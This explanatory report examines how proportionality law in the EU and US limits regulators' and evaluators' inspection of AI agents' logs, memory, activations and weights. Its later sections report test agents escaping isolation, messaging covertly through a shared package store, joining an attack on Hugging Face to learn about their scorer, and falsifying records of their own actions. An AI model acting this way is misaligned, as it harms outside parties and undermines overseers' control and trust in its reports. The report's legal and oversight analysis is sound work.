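# How Much Inspection of an AI Agent's Internals Can Oversight Proportionately Demand?

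## What is inside an AI agent, and what does a proportionality test ask?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as email, files, browsers or code. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent can open an inbox, check a calendar, write a reply and send it without anyone approving each step. Somebody has to check that it does this safely. Because an agent can behave well for bad reasons, the people who oversee agents increasingly ask to inspect their internals as well as their behaviour. The internals are everything about an agent beyond its visible actions, from the notes it stores to the numbers it computes while it runs.

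That material also contains a lot of information about other people. An agent that answers letters holds those letters, so whoever inspects the agent may read them. Courts in Europe and many other countries handle conflicts like this with the proportionality test, a legal test of whether an interference with a right has a legitimate aim and is suitable, necessary and balanced. The underlying idea, as Jackson (2015) explains in *Constitutional Law in an Age of Proportionality*, is that governments must justify their intrusions on freedom, and greater intrusions need stronger justifications.

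### One agent, one email

Suppose a clinic gives an agent access to its mailbox and appointment calendar. On Monday a patient asks to move her Thursday appointment. She adds that a new antidepressant leaves her drowsy in the mornings, and that her brother, who usually drives her, is in hospital.

The agent opens the message, searches the calendar, finds a slot on Friday at three, moves the booking and sends a confirmation. The action log records each step, with the time, the tool and the content of the request. According to Navaie in *Agentic AI's Hidden Data Trail*, a typical agent by default keeps detailed logs of the instructions it received and of what it did, where and when. The logs stay until someone deletes them, and deletion often leaves fragments behind. Connected services may also keep copies, so deleting the clinic's records may not remove those held by the calendar company.

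Between opening the email and moving the booking, the model produces written reasoning, the text in which it works out an answer. Engineers also call this its chain of thought, and nobody at the clinic needs to see it. Here the model might write, in a few lines, that mornings are bad because of the medication, so afternoon slots come first. Some operators store this text alongside the action log, while some developers show users only a summary and keep the full text on their own servers for a limited time.

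Once the confirmation has gone out, the agent saves a note that reads "prefers afternoons, drowsy on new medication, no driver at present." This is agent memory, which is information an agent stores and retrieves in later steps or sessions. Navaie points out that even short reflections, which an agent saves only to do better next time, can build up into long-lived profiles of behaviour. New America's *AI Agents and Memory* describes a shift from apps that each stored their own data to agents whose memory spreads across tools, devices and sessions. Much of this happens through the Model Context Protocol, a technical standard for connecting AI models to outside services.

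The model processes all this text as numbers. It splits the email into tokens, fragments of about a word each, and turns each token into a long row of numbers that changes as it passes through the model's layers. The numbers a model computes inside its layers while processing a particular input are called activations. The weights are the fixed numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model behaves. The activations are computed from the patient's email, while the weights are the same for every clinic that uses the model, and her email doesn't change them unless the developer later trains on it.

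A model with 80 layers that passes 8,192 numbers per token from each layer to the next, a realistic size for a large open-weight model, produces about 330 million such numbers for a 500-token email. That count excludes the values computed within each layer. Operators normally have no reason to store any of these values. The software caches some intermediate results so that the model need not reprocess the whole conversation for each new word, and sometimes keeps that cache for minutes or hours before overwriting it. It discards the rest almost immediately.

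An overseer who wants activations therefore has to capture them as they occur. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect one property, such as deception, from activations. The need to capture activations also matters legally. A court that orders the clinic to produce its action log is asking for a record that already exists, whereas inspecting activations requires either creating a new record or running the probe live and keeping only its score.

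On Wednesday the patient's mother, who attends the same clinic, asks for an appointment. The agent retrieves Monday's note and suggests that she come on Friday afternoon with her daughter, since the usual driver is unavailable. The suggestion may be welcome, but it may also be how the mother learns that her son is in hospital. This report uses the term cross-context state for anything an agent carries from one task, user or session into another. A memory entry becomes cross-context state when the agent uses it for a different task. New America gives a milder case, in which a user asks an assistant to find a physical therapist and the agent later uses that request, unprompted, to recommend insurance coverage while the user is applying for disability accommodations.

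### Who inspects, and whom the inspection exposes

An overseer is anyone who checks an agent. The clinic's case could involve five overseers, who want to know different things.

| Overseer | What they want to know |
|---|---|
| The developer | Whether the model has a fault that will recur at every customer, including a tendency to deceive |
| The clinic | Whether the agent booked the right patient, followed the house rules and kept confidences |
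| An outside evaluator | What the model is capable of, and whether it behaves differently under test |
| A regulator | Whether the product meets its legal duties and the company's assurances hold up |
| A court | What happened to this patient, on this date, in this dispute |

These questions require different material. A judge deciding who told the mother about her son needs the action log and the memory entry, and would have little use for 330 million numbers. An evaluator looking for hidden deception may want white-box access, which covers activations and weights, rather than black-box access, which covers only inputs and outputs. But that evaluator could do much of the work on emails written for the test. Deeper access therefore does not always expose more about real people. Reading the clinic's log reveals more about the patient than examining the weights during a test on invented emails.

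Inspection also affects different kinds of people. The clinic's staff are the agent's users, and its records show their instructions, working hours and mistakes. The patient and her brother are third parties, people whose data the agent holds but who are neither its users nor its overseers. The patient chose to write to the clinic, but her brother did nothing and has no practical way of finding out that the agent's memory contains a line about him. Consent therefore does little to justify inspecting these records. New America observes that a single request can set off actions across dozens of services that the user neither authorises nor sees, and the user's relatives have even less knowledge of those actions or control over them.

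Inspection can also harm the developer, whose weights and methods are valuable as long as competitors lack them. An agent's written reasoning may reveal some of this information. A similar conflict has already arisen in European law over simpler systems. *Restricting access to AI decision-making in the public interest* (Warthon, 2024) discusses a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency, in which a person's right to learn how the agency had calculated a score conflicted with the agency's trade secrets. An Advocate General, who advises the EU's Court of Justice, accepted that the secrets deserved some weight. But he concluded that they could not justify refusing all information, because a complete refusal would undermine the essence of the right to data protection.

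### The four steps

*Proportionality Balancing and Global Constitutionalism* (Stone Sweet and Mathews, 2008) describes the four-step test judges apply once a claimant has shown that a public measure interferes with a right. The judge first checks that the measure has a legitimate aim, one the authority may pursue at all. The second step is suitability, which requires that the measure actually help achieve that aim. Necessity is stricter, because the measure fails if a less intrusive one would achieve the aim equally well. The last step is balancing, where the gain must be worth the harm to the right. A measure that fails any step is unlawful, and the judge need not consider the remaining steps.

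Stone Sweet and Mathews recount a simple example, a Prussian case from July 1886. The police, citing public safety, ordered a landowner to remove a post at the edge of his property. The aim was legitimate, since the police were responsible for protecting people from accidents. The order was suitable, since removing the post would prevent people from walking into it. But it failed the necessity test. The Prussian Higher Administrative Court held that the police could have required the owner to light the post after dark, which would have dealt with the danger and let him keep the post.

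The case ended there, so we have to change the facts to reach the last step. Suppose no lamp would stay lit on that stretch of road and only removing the post would work. A modern judge would then ask how many people walked into the post, how badly they were hurt, and what the owner would lose. The judge might well let the post stay if it held up the roof of the owner's barn and caused only a bruise or two a year, but would order the removal of an ornamental post on a busy road.

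A measure fails the necessity step only if a less restrictive one would achieve its aim equally well. Robert Alexy, the German legal theorist on whom Stone Sweet and Mathews draw, explains necessity through Pareto optimality, the economist's term for a state in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. If the landowner can keep his post while the public is just as safe, the harsher order cannot be justified. If a lamp would prevent only half the accidents, the landowner cannot win on necessity, and the shortfall in safety becomes one of the things to weigh at the end. The same steps apply when a developer or regulator wants to inspect an agent's internals. To win on necessity, a patient must show that the overseer could have looked at something less private that would have served its purpose equally well.

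### From the Prussian police to the EU Charter

The judges of 1886 were enforcing the word "necessary" in the Prussian General Law of 1794. In the late eighteenth century, when "police" covered nearly everything the state did for public welfare, German jurists had begun to argue for limits on it. Günther Heinrich von Berg wrote that the police power "may go no farther than its own goals require". Carl Gottlieb Svarez, who drafted the General Law, gave the police the task of taking the "necessary measures" for public peace, security and order. For most of a century no court could hold the police to that limit. The Higher Administrative Court opened in 1875, and by the 1880s it was annulling police orders that went further than necessary. In another case from 1886, it held that the police could not close a whole shop because its owner was distributing brandy without a licence.

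These courts mostly applied the necessity step, which can produce strange results on its own. Stone Sweet and Mathews describe two judgments from 1929 on a law that let private citizens detain fleeing suspects. In the first, a hunter had shot and wounded a trespasser who ran from him. The court in Jena considered only whether the hunter had a gentler way of stopping the man, found that he had none, and held the shooting permissible. It expressly declined to weigh the interests against each other. In the second, a motorist had driven into the path of an oncoming car to make it stop. The court in Hamburg did weigh the interests, considering whether the danger was proportionate to the interest in catching the wrongdoer.

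The Hamburg approach prevailed after the war. Rupprecht Krauss argued in an influential 1953 dissertation that, if necessity were the only limit, a negligible public interest could justify a severe infringement of a right. West Germany's new Federal Constitutional Court first separated necessity from balancing in a 1958 case about a Bavarian pharmacy law. It announced in 1965 that proportionality had constitutional status, and in 1968 that the principle governed all state action. The test spread from Germany across Europe and to Canada, South Africa and Israel, as did a long dispute over whether judges can weigh a right against a public interest.

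In EU law, the test is written into Article 52(1) of the Charter of Fundamental Rights (European Union, 2012). Subject to proportionality, the article permits limits on Charter rights only where they are necessary and genuinely serve an objective of general interest or the rights of others. It also requires, separately from the four steps, that a law provide for the limit and that the limit respect the essence of the right. If an inspector had an excellent reason to read an agent's memory but no statute authorizing the request, the request would therefore fail before the weighing began.

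Article 8(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights, an older treaty that also covers states outside the EU, sets a similar test in different words. It allows a public authority to interfere with private life, home or correspondence only in accordance with the law, and only where this is necessary in a democratic society for one of several aims, including national security, public safety, the prevention of crime, the protection of health and the rights of others. Under Article 52(3) of the Charter, a Charter right that corresponds to a Convention right has the same meaning and scope, though EU law may give more protection. Judges developed the four-step structure, which neither text lists, and Stone Sweet and Mathews note that the European courts usually leave out a separate stage for the legitimate aim.

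### Whom the test binds

The Charter and the Convention apply to public bodies. legalblog.ie's *Scope of Charter* summarises Article 51 as applying the Charter to EU institutions, and to member states only when they are implementing EU law. A national regulator enforcing an EU statute on AI must therefore satisfy Article 52(1) when it demands a company's records, but a private developer reading its own agent's memory does not have to, at least not directly. Rights do affect private disputes indirectly. In its 1958 *Lüth* judgment, the German Constitutional Court required judges to interpret private law in the light of constitutional rights.

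For private developers, the most important rules are those on data protection, above all the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Webber (2026), in *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI*, applies two of its principles to companies that run agents. They may use personal data only for the purposes they specified (purpose limitation), and only the data those purposes require (data minimisation). She asks, for example, whether a procurement agent needs entire litigation files or just a supplier's risk score. The same question applies to the people who check agents. A safety team that wants to know how often the clinic's agent writes to the wrong person may need only a count of misdirected messages, without their text.

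A company also needs a legal ground for handling the data, and for safety checks the natural candidate is the legitimate-interests test in Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR. The company must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests or rights of the people concerned must not override it. These conditions resemble the four steps above, but here the company first assesses its own processing, and a regulator or court may review that assessment later or not at all.

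The clinic makes this harder in two ways. First, its emails contain health data, which Article 9 of the GDPR protects more strictly. A legitimate interest is therefore not enough, and the company must also fit within a specific exception, such as explicit consent or the provision of health care. Second, the GDPR places most duties on the controller, the party that decides why and how to use the data. This is ordinarily the clinic, with the developer acting on its instructions, but a developer that goes through patients' emails for its own safety research takes on a controller's duties for that work. Warthon describes a related problem in which controllers have to justify what they disclose or withhold about an automated system, but the technology provider often holds the knowledge they need to do so.

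It is unclear how well these principles fit agents. New America argues that agents recombine data on the fly, which makes it nearly impossible to define purposes in advance, and that when memory is spread over many tools, it is hard even to identify what an agent has collected. Navaie is more optimistic, arguing that agents need better engineering habits rather than a new theory of privacy. For example, operators could tag every log, cache and note from one run with the same label so that a single command can delete them all. Both may be right, since a careful operator could adopt these habits even if the law has trouble enforcing the principles against a careless one.

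### The American alternative

Jackson notes that scholars often view the United States as an outlier in the spread of proportionality. American courts have several tests for interferences with rights, and which one applies depends on who wants the information and why.

When the government wants to inspect an agent's internals, the starting point is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court restated how courts apply it. A court first determines whether officials intruded on a reasonable expectation of privacy. If they did, they conducted a search, and the search must be reasonable. In a criminal investigation, that generally means a warrant from a neutral magistrate, who must find probable cause and describe the scope of the search with particularity. The police in *Chatrie* had obtained phone-location records from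 Google to find a bank robber. The Court held that this was a search even though a company held the records, and left the lower court to decide whether the warrant was adequate. It compared the records to emails, documents and photographs, which people regard as their own even when Google stores them. An agent's stored correspondence seems similar.

The Fourth Amendment lacks the necessity step, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ontario v. Quon* (2010) shows. A California police department had issued pagers to its officers, and Sergeant Jeff Quon kept exceeding the monthly character limit. To find out whether the limit was too low for police work, the chief obtained transcripts of two months of messages. Many were private and some were sexually explicit. The appeals court held the search unreasonable because the chief had simpler options, such as warning Quon in advance or letting him black out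 the personal messages. The Supreme Court reversed. It wrote that it had repeatedly refused to treat only the least intrusive search as reasonable, because judges looking back at an official's decision can almost always imagine some alternative. It was enough that the chief had a legitimate, work-related purpose and that the review was not excessive in scope.

The landowner of 1886 would have had a much harder time before that court, and the patient's brother might have too. Three people who had exchanged messages with Quon also sued, and they are the case's closest parallel to the third parties in an agent's memory. The Court never decided whether they had a privacy right of their own. They had argued only that a search unreasonable towards Quon was unreasonable towards them, so their claims failed when his did.

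In *The Fourth Amendment in the Balance*, Strossen (1988) objected that a general reasonableness standard is subjective and protects constitutional rights too little. She proposed that courts look for the least intrusive alternative, but the Supreme Court declined to adopt that approach in *Quon*.

Other parts of American constitutional law do require a close fit between means and ends. Under strict scrutiny, the most demanding standard, the government must show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, and courts look for less restrictive alternatives much as a German court would. Unlike in German review, Stone Sweet and Mathews point out, a law that passes usually stands without a separate balancing step. A middle standard, intermediate scrutiny, governs many restrictions on speech. Valeska (2026), in *Intermediate Scrutiny as Proportionality Review in First Amendment Doctrine*,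 studied 434 federal appeals decided between 2006 and 2025 and found that courts increasingly demand evidence, measure the burden on speech and consider narrower options. Challengers won about 40 percent of these appeals, against roughly 27 percent in an earlier study covering 1983 to 2005. But he sees two Supreme Court decisions of 2025, on TikTok and on age checks for pornography sites, as signs of a return to deference. The family of tests he studies includes the one for compelled disclosures, which a developer might try to invoke against a law that orders it to reveal information about its models.

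American scholars disagree about whether to go further. Jamal Greene has urged courts to adopt proportionality openly, as a more nuanced method than treating rights as trumps, but *Proportionality in the Age of Populism* argues that it may not be the best choice for the United States.

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(1) already limits discovery, the stage of a civil lawsuit at which each side can demand documents from the other, to material that is relevant and proportional to the needs of the case. A judge considers the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the material would help, and whether the burden or expense outweighs the likely benefit. The rule does not list the privacy of people outside the case as a separate factor, so a patient whose emails are in the agent's memory depends on a party or a judge to raise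 it as part of the burden.

None of this constrains a private American developer that inspects its own agent on its own initiative, because the Fourth Amendment restrains only the government. Such a developer is limited instead by contracts, state privacy laws and federal statutes for particular sectors. The clinic falls under one of the stricter statutes, HIPAA (1996). Its privacy rules require clinics and the contractors who handle their records to make reasonable efforts to use and disclose only the minimum information necessary for the purpose, with exceptions that include treatment. No such rule would cover an agent that handled a furniture shop's mail.

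## What can regulators and outside evaluators demand to see today?

The European Commission holds the broadest legal power to look inside an AI model, which it exercises through its AI Office, the department that supervises the makers of large models under the EU's AI Act. Until 2 August 2026, the office could only approach developers informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Anthropic, for example, agreed in June to share its Mythos model with the EU only after months of requests, according to The Next Web. Since 2 August, the office has been able to compel developers to cooperate. American regulators have so far relied mainly on documents and testimony, and outside evaluators see whatever a developer agrees to show them.

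### Documents first, then the model

The Commission's powers concern general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and underlie most agents. Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission may demand the technical documentation that a developer has to keep, and any additional information it needs to assess whether the developer complies with the Act. It must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline of its request, and the developer may be fined for a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer. The Commission will normally receive test results and descriptions of safeguards, but "additional information" is open-ended and could include an agent's logs if the Commission needed them to assess compliance.

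Article 92 lets the AI Office, or experts working for the Commission, evaluate the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the office may do this to check compliance only if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale harms from the most capable models, without requesting documents first. In both cases it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it doesn't need a court's permission.

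The office therefore has some choice over how soon it can request access to a model, depending on how it frames its inquiry. Suppose it suspects that a model conceals its intentions from testers. If it investigates whether the developer tested for this properly, it must find the developer's documents insufficient before it can request access. If it investigates the risk itself, it can request access immediately. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among the systemic risks, so an inquiry into a deceptive agent would often qualify for the quicker route.

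The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin quoted by The Next Web, points out that a company can be fined just for refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation.

### As much access as an employee has

Article 92 lets the Commission request access to a model through an API, which other software uses to send the model inputs and receive its outputs, or through "further appropriate technical means". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out the details.

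Under Article 2 of that regulation, the Commission must specify the technical means, components and conditions of the access it wants. The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". It may include source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the "system state" while someone interacts with the model. "System state" appears to cover activations, so an evaluator could run a probe while the model works, or alter the activations and see whether the answer changes.

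The access may also include every level that the developer grants its own employees, though the list is open-ended and doesn't limit the Commission to those levels. What the Commission can justify requesting therefore depends partly on how much access a developer gives its staff. If fifty engineers can open customers' conversations to trace faults, the Commission has a basis in the text for asking to do the same. That basis is weaker if the developer has locked its engineers out.

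The Commission may require the developer to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's access, to the extent necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This is reasonable because a developer that can see the test questions can train its model to pass. But an access log is also the usual way to find out later who opened a patient's email, and the regulation does not require the Commission to keep its own log. With logging off, the developer could not tell the clinic whose records an evaluator had read, so the clinic could not inform the patient.

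Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must check the expert's security arrangements and consider the expert's ties to the developer, including any contracts over at least the previous twelve months (Articles 3 and 4). The developer may object in writing if it doubts the expert's independence.

Articles 5 to 7 and 10 concern formal proceedings and fines. The Commission can demand information or access without first opening proceedings. After the Commission issues preliminary findings, the developer has at least 21 days to respond in no more than 50 pages. The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Its investigative steps restart that period, but the total generally cannot exceed ten years.

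Article 14, on the delivery of documents, also provides for "real or near real-time information" shared through APIs, and lets the Commission decide the method and duration. This suggests that the drafters expected some live feeds, though the provision does not by itself create a right to one. A feed from a deployed agent would carry users' data, which a test session need not include.

### The text against the four steps

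| Step | What the rules provide | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | Article 92 names two aims, and each request must state its purpose and reasons | Little |
| Suitability | Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" | Any duty to show that a particular kind of access reveals what the evaluator is looking for |
| Necessity | For compliance checks, documents come before evaluations | The same order for systemic risks, and any order among forms of access |
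| Balancing | The Commission weighs harm to the supplier of a document before disclosing it | Any weighing of users' or third parties' privacy before the Commission gains access |

The implementing regulation mentions the principle of proportionality once, in its first recital, as a reason for making the Commission specify the access it wants. A specific order is easier for a developer to contest, but it can still require too much access. The word "proportionate" appears only in the annex, where it applies to the number and length of attachments to a developer's reply.

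Necessity is harder to assess because the relevant provisions are scattered. Article 2(4) of the regulation obliges the developer to provide access to all the elements "necessary" for the evaluation. This sets a minimum for what the developer must provide but does not limit what the Commission may request. That limit comes from Article 78 of the AI Act, the confidentiality article. It allows authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing risk and exercising their powers, and requires them to delete the data once they no longer need it. The implementing regulation extends those duties to outside experts. The deletion duty may have no effect for a long time if a file remains useful until the period for imposing a fine ends.

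The Act is more explicit about high-risk systems, those for sensitive uses such as hiring or credit scoring. Under Article 74, a national authority can obtain a high-risk system's source code only if it gives reasons for the request and needs the code to assess whether the system conforms to the Act. It must also have exhausted the tests and checks it can carry out with the developer's data and documents, or found them insufficient. As in the Prussian case, where the authority had to try a lamp before ordering the owner to remove the post, it must try the less intrusive measure first. The clause has had little use because the EU postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

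A similar clause for general-purpose models would have to rank the forms of access, and the ranking would depend on whose interests came first. The developer would probably rank access to its weights highest, while the patient would rank access to customers' logs highest.

The steps missing from the text still apply, because the Commission is an EU institution and Article 52(1) of the Charter governs each of its access decisions. A developer can challenge a decision before the EU's General Court, but it would mostly argue about its own burden and secrets. Someone would have to raise the patient's interests separately, and she is unlikely to know there is anything to challenge.

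### Who looks after the patient?

The regulation carefully protects business secrets. Under Articles 8 and 9, companies that supply documents can mark confidential passages, provide redacted versions and object before the Commission discloses a passage against their wishes. The Commission gives unredacted documents only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts who accept terms of disclosure. In exceptional cases it may protect the supplier further by withholding even that access, if the harm to the supplier would "on balance" outweigh the document's importance for the other side's right to be heard.

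The regulation never mentions personal data, users or third parties. Article 9 does protect the confidential information of "any natural or legal person", which includes the patient. But it applies to material that the Commission obtains for formal proceedings, so it may not cover earlier evaluations. It also limits only what the Commission discloses to others, and the Commission's own staff may still read everything. The Commission may also treat passages as non-confidential if their originator does not identify them as confidential when asked, and nobody is likely to ask the patient or her brother.

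Their protection comes from general law. The AI Act leaves EU data protection law intact, and Regulation 2018/1725, the GDPR's counterpart for EU institutions, binds the Commission. It contains the GDPR's principles of purpose limitation and data minimisation and requires an impact assessment before high-risk processing. It also gives people a right to complain to the European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent authority that can order the Commission to stop the processing.

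As under the GDPR, processing health data requires a specific exception, here from Article 10 of Regulation 2018/1725. The most likely exception is substantial public interest, which requires a basis in EU law that is proportionate and contains "suitable and specific measures" to safeguard the people concerned. The Commission could argue that the duties of confidentiality and deletion in Article 78 of the AI Act are such measures. The patient could reply that these duties are general, that the drafters wrote them mainly with companies in mind, and that the one instrument devoted to access contains no measure for people like her. Her argument seems stronger if evaluators read real clinic emails, though it would hardly arise if they used invented ones.

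The remedies are also weak. An institution that obtains someone's data from another source must normally inform that person, unless doing so would take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the purpose of the processing. A set of logs can include thousands of third parties, so the Commission could easily invoke this exception. The Supervisor could fine the Commission at most €50,000 per infringement and €500,000 a year for ignoring an order, whereas a developer that blocks the Commission can be fined up to 3 percent of its turnover.

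### Does a power over models reach an agent's memory?

The AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which combines a model with other components such as a user interface. By this definition, the clinic's agent is a system. Its weights and activations are part of the model, but the note about the drowsy patient is in a database that the software consults. Article 92 concerns access to "the general-purpose AI model", so on a plain reading it does not cover the note.

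Two phrases in the European Commission's implementing regulation complicate that reading. Access may extend to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and a developer may well store its customers' agent memory on the same servers. Access may also extend to the system state during an interaction. When the agent retrieves the note, the software inserts the text into the model's input, where it affects the activations from then on. An evaluator watching a live session would therefore be inspecting part of the memory, whether or not Article 92 covers the database.

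If a company builds an AI system, such as an agent, on its own model and sells it under its own name, Article 75 of the Act lets the AI Office supervise the system as well as the model, with the powers of a national product-safety authority. A Council of the EU document on the Digital Omnibus, the package that amended the Act in July 2026, describes a plan to centralise oversight of many more such systems in the AI Office. National authorities would ordinarily still oversee an agent that a small software firm builds on another company's model.

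Article 92 is probably best read as letting evaluators examine memory on the developer's own servers when they need it to understand the model's behaviour. It doesn't cover a database on the clinic's computers, because the duty to give access rests on the model's provider. In many evaluations, testers would not have to settle what the article covers, because they can give the agent an invented memory. The question becomes urgent when misconduct has already happened and the evidence is in a deployed agent's memory.

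### The break-ins of summer 2026

The Commission's first serious cases came from misconduct of this kind, although it happened in tests. In early July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark on which agents try to break into software through a specified flaw. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that many tasks were impossible by mistake, and that agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some found they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have wanted clues about how the automated scorer worked.

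OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened, according to Fortune's (2026) account of the company's technical report. Anthropic disclosed on 31 July that its own models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, and Fortune (2026) reported this as the EU was expanding its enforcement team. Commission officials confirmed the same day that they were talking to both companies, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Their power to compel answers began on 2 August.

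The Commission started with written requests for information, and by late August it had asked more than 30 AI companies about safety, security and training (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). OpenAI and Anthropic had also handed over documents voluntarily, which the AI Office judged insufficient. It then sent both companies formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the office's requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

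Whether the Act applies to these incidents is in dispute. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents them as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Both break-ins happened during tests, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. The agents did reach real servers, but the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape hardly fits that definition.

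In the Commission's favor, Article 55 obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use. About 5 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The exemption is harder to claim for that model than for the prototype because, as Wijk and colleagues note, OpenAI had already deployed it publicly. If the companies' reading prevailed, the Commission's power would begin only when a model is on the market and handling real people's correspondence. It would not cover the laboratory, where an inspector can usually do the work without seeing any of that correspondence.

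The Commission could open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. The Commission has therefore not yet publicly tested its power to demand weights, activations or employee-level access from either company.

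### What outsiders have seen by agreement

The outsiders who examined the Hugging Face breach most closely had no legal powers. They were Wijk and Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate, about matters such as what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI decided which dates the investigation would cover. It first invited the researchers for two days, then asked them back twice, for a total of six days.

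They received the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, that included the agents' raw written reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or query the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. Their scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the agents' later compromise of the company's own infrastructure.

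OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty snippets, compared with more than a hundred in the private version, and the researchers paraphrased some of the others. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They stand by their findings, but admit that their judgment during drafting and editing was affected by a worry that too unwelcome a report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this.

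Time limited the researchers as much as access did. Three people could not read millions of tokens per transcript in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. These agents made errors that the researchers sometimes took a while to notice, and the researchers could not rule out that the model had misled them. The transcripts were not fully reliable either, because in about 7 percent of them agents had falsified some records of their own actions, though only in small tests.

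The record of a laboratory test can contain outsiders' personal data if the agents break out. These agents had used credentials they found on the internet, entered Hugging Face's servers and run code in a computing environment that belonged to another company's customer. Those outsiders had no part in the agreement between OpenAI and its investigators.

METR had much more time at Anthropic. In October 2026 the company announced that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead, it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent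 over eleven weeks on the work without payment, with staff equal to about two and a half full-time people. They conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

The resulting report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. In a notice at the top, METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see how much evidence was withheld, but they have to trust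 METR about what that evidence shows.

The same terms applied to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on a private version of the company's report. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under the opposite arrangement in an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing. It is hard to generalise from so few cases, but a developer has less to redact when evaluators have had limited access.

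The known redactions in these reports protect developers' intellectual property and competitive position. METR's work at Anthropic also shows that deep access need not involve much personal data about outsiders, since evaluators can learn a great deal about a company from benchmark scores and headcounts while learning very little about anyone's patients. Researchers have proposed ways of grading evaluators' access, and such a scale would need to measure the exposure of both company information and outsiders' personal data.

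### Reports and subpoenas in the United States

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report on new models before releasing them and notify the state's emergency services office of critical safety incidents. They may redact trade secrets from what they publish, but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the originals for five years. The statute gives officials no right to examine a model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) write in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that even the reporting duty did not cover the Hugging Face breach. That duty is limited to narrowly defined events involving death, bodily injury or catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The paper describes the six-day visit to OpenAI as the only external investigation of the breach.

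The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can demand more from a particular company. CBS News reported that the agency was seeking documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies in an inquiry into possible consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Axios reported that it had since demanded testimony (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026). The demands cover evidence about a company's conduct, and nobody has reported that they extend to weights or activations.

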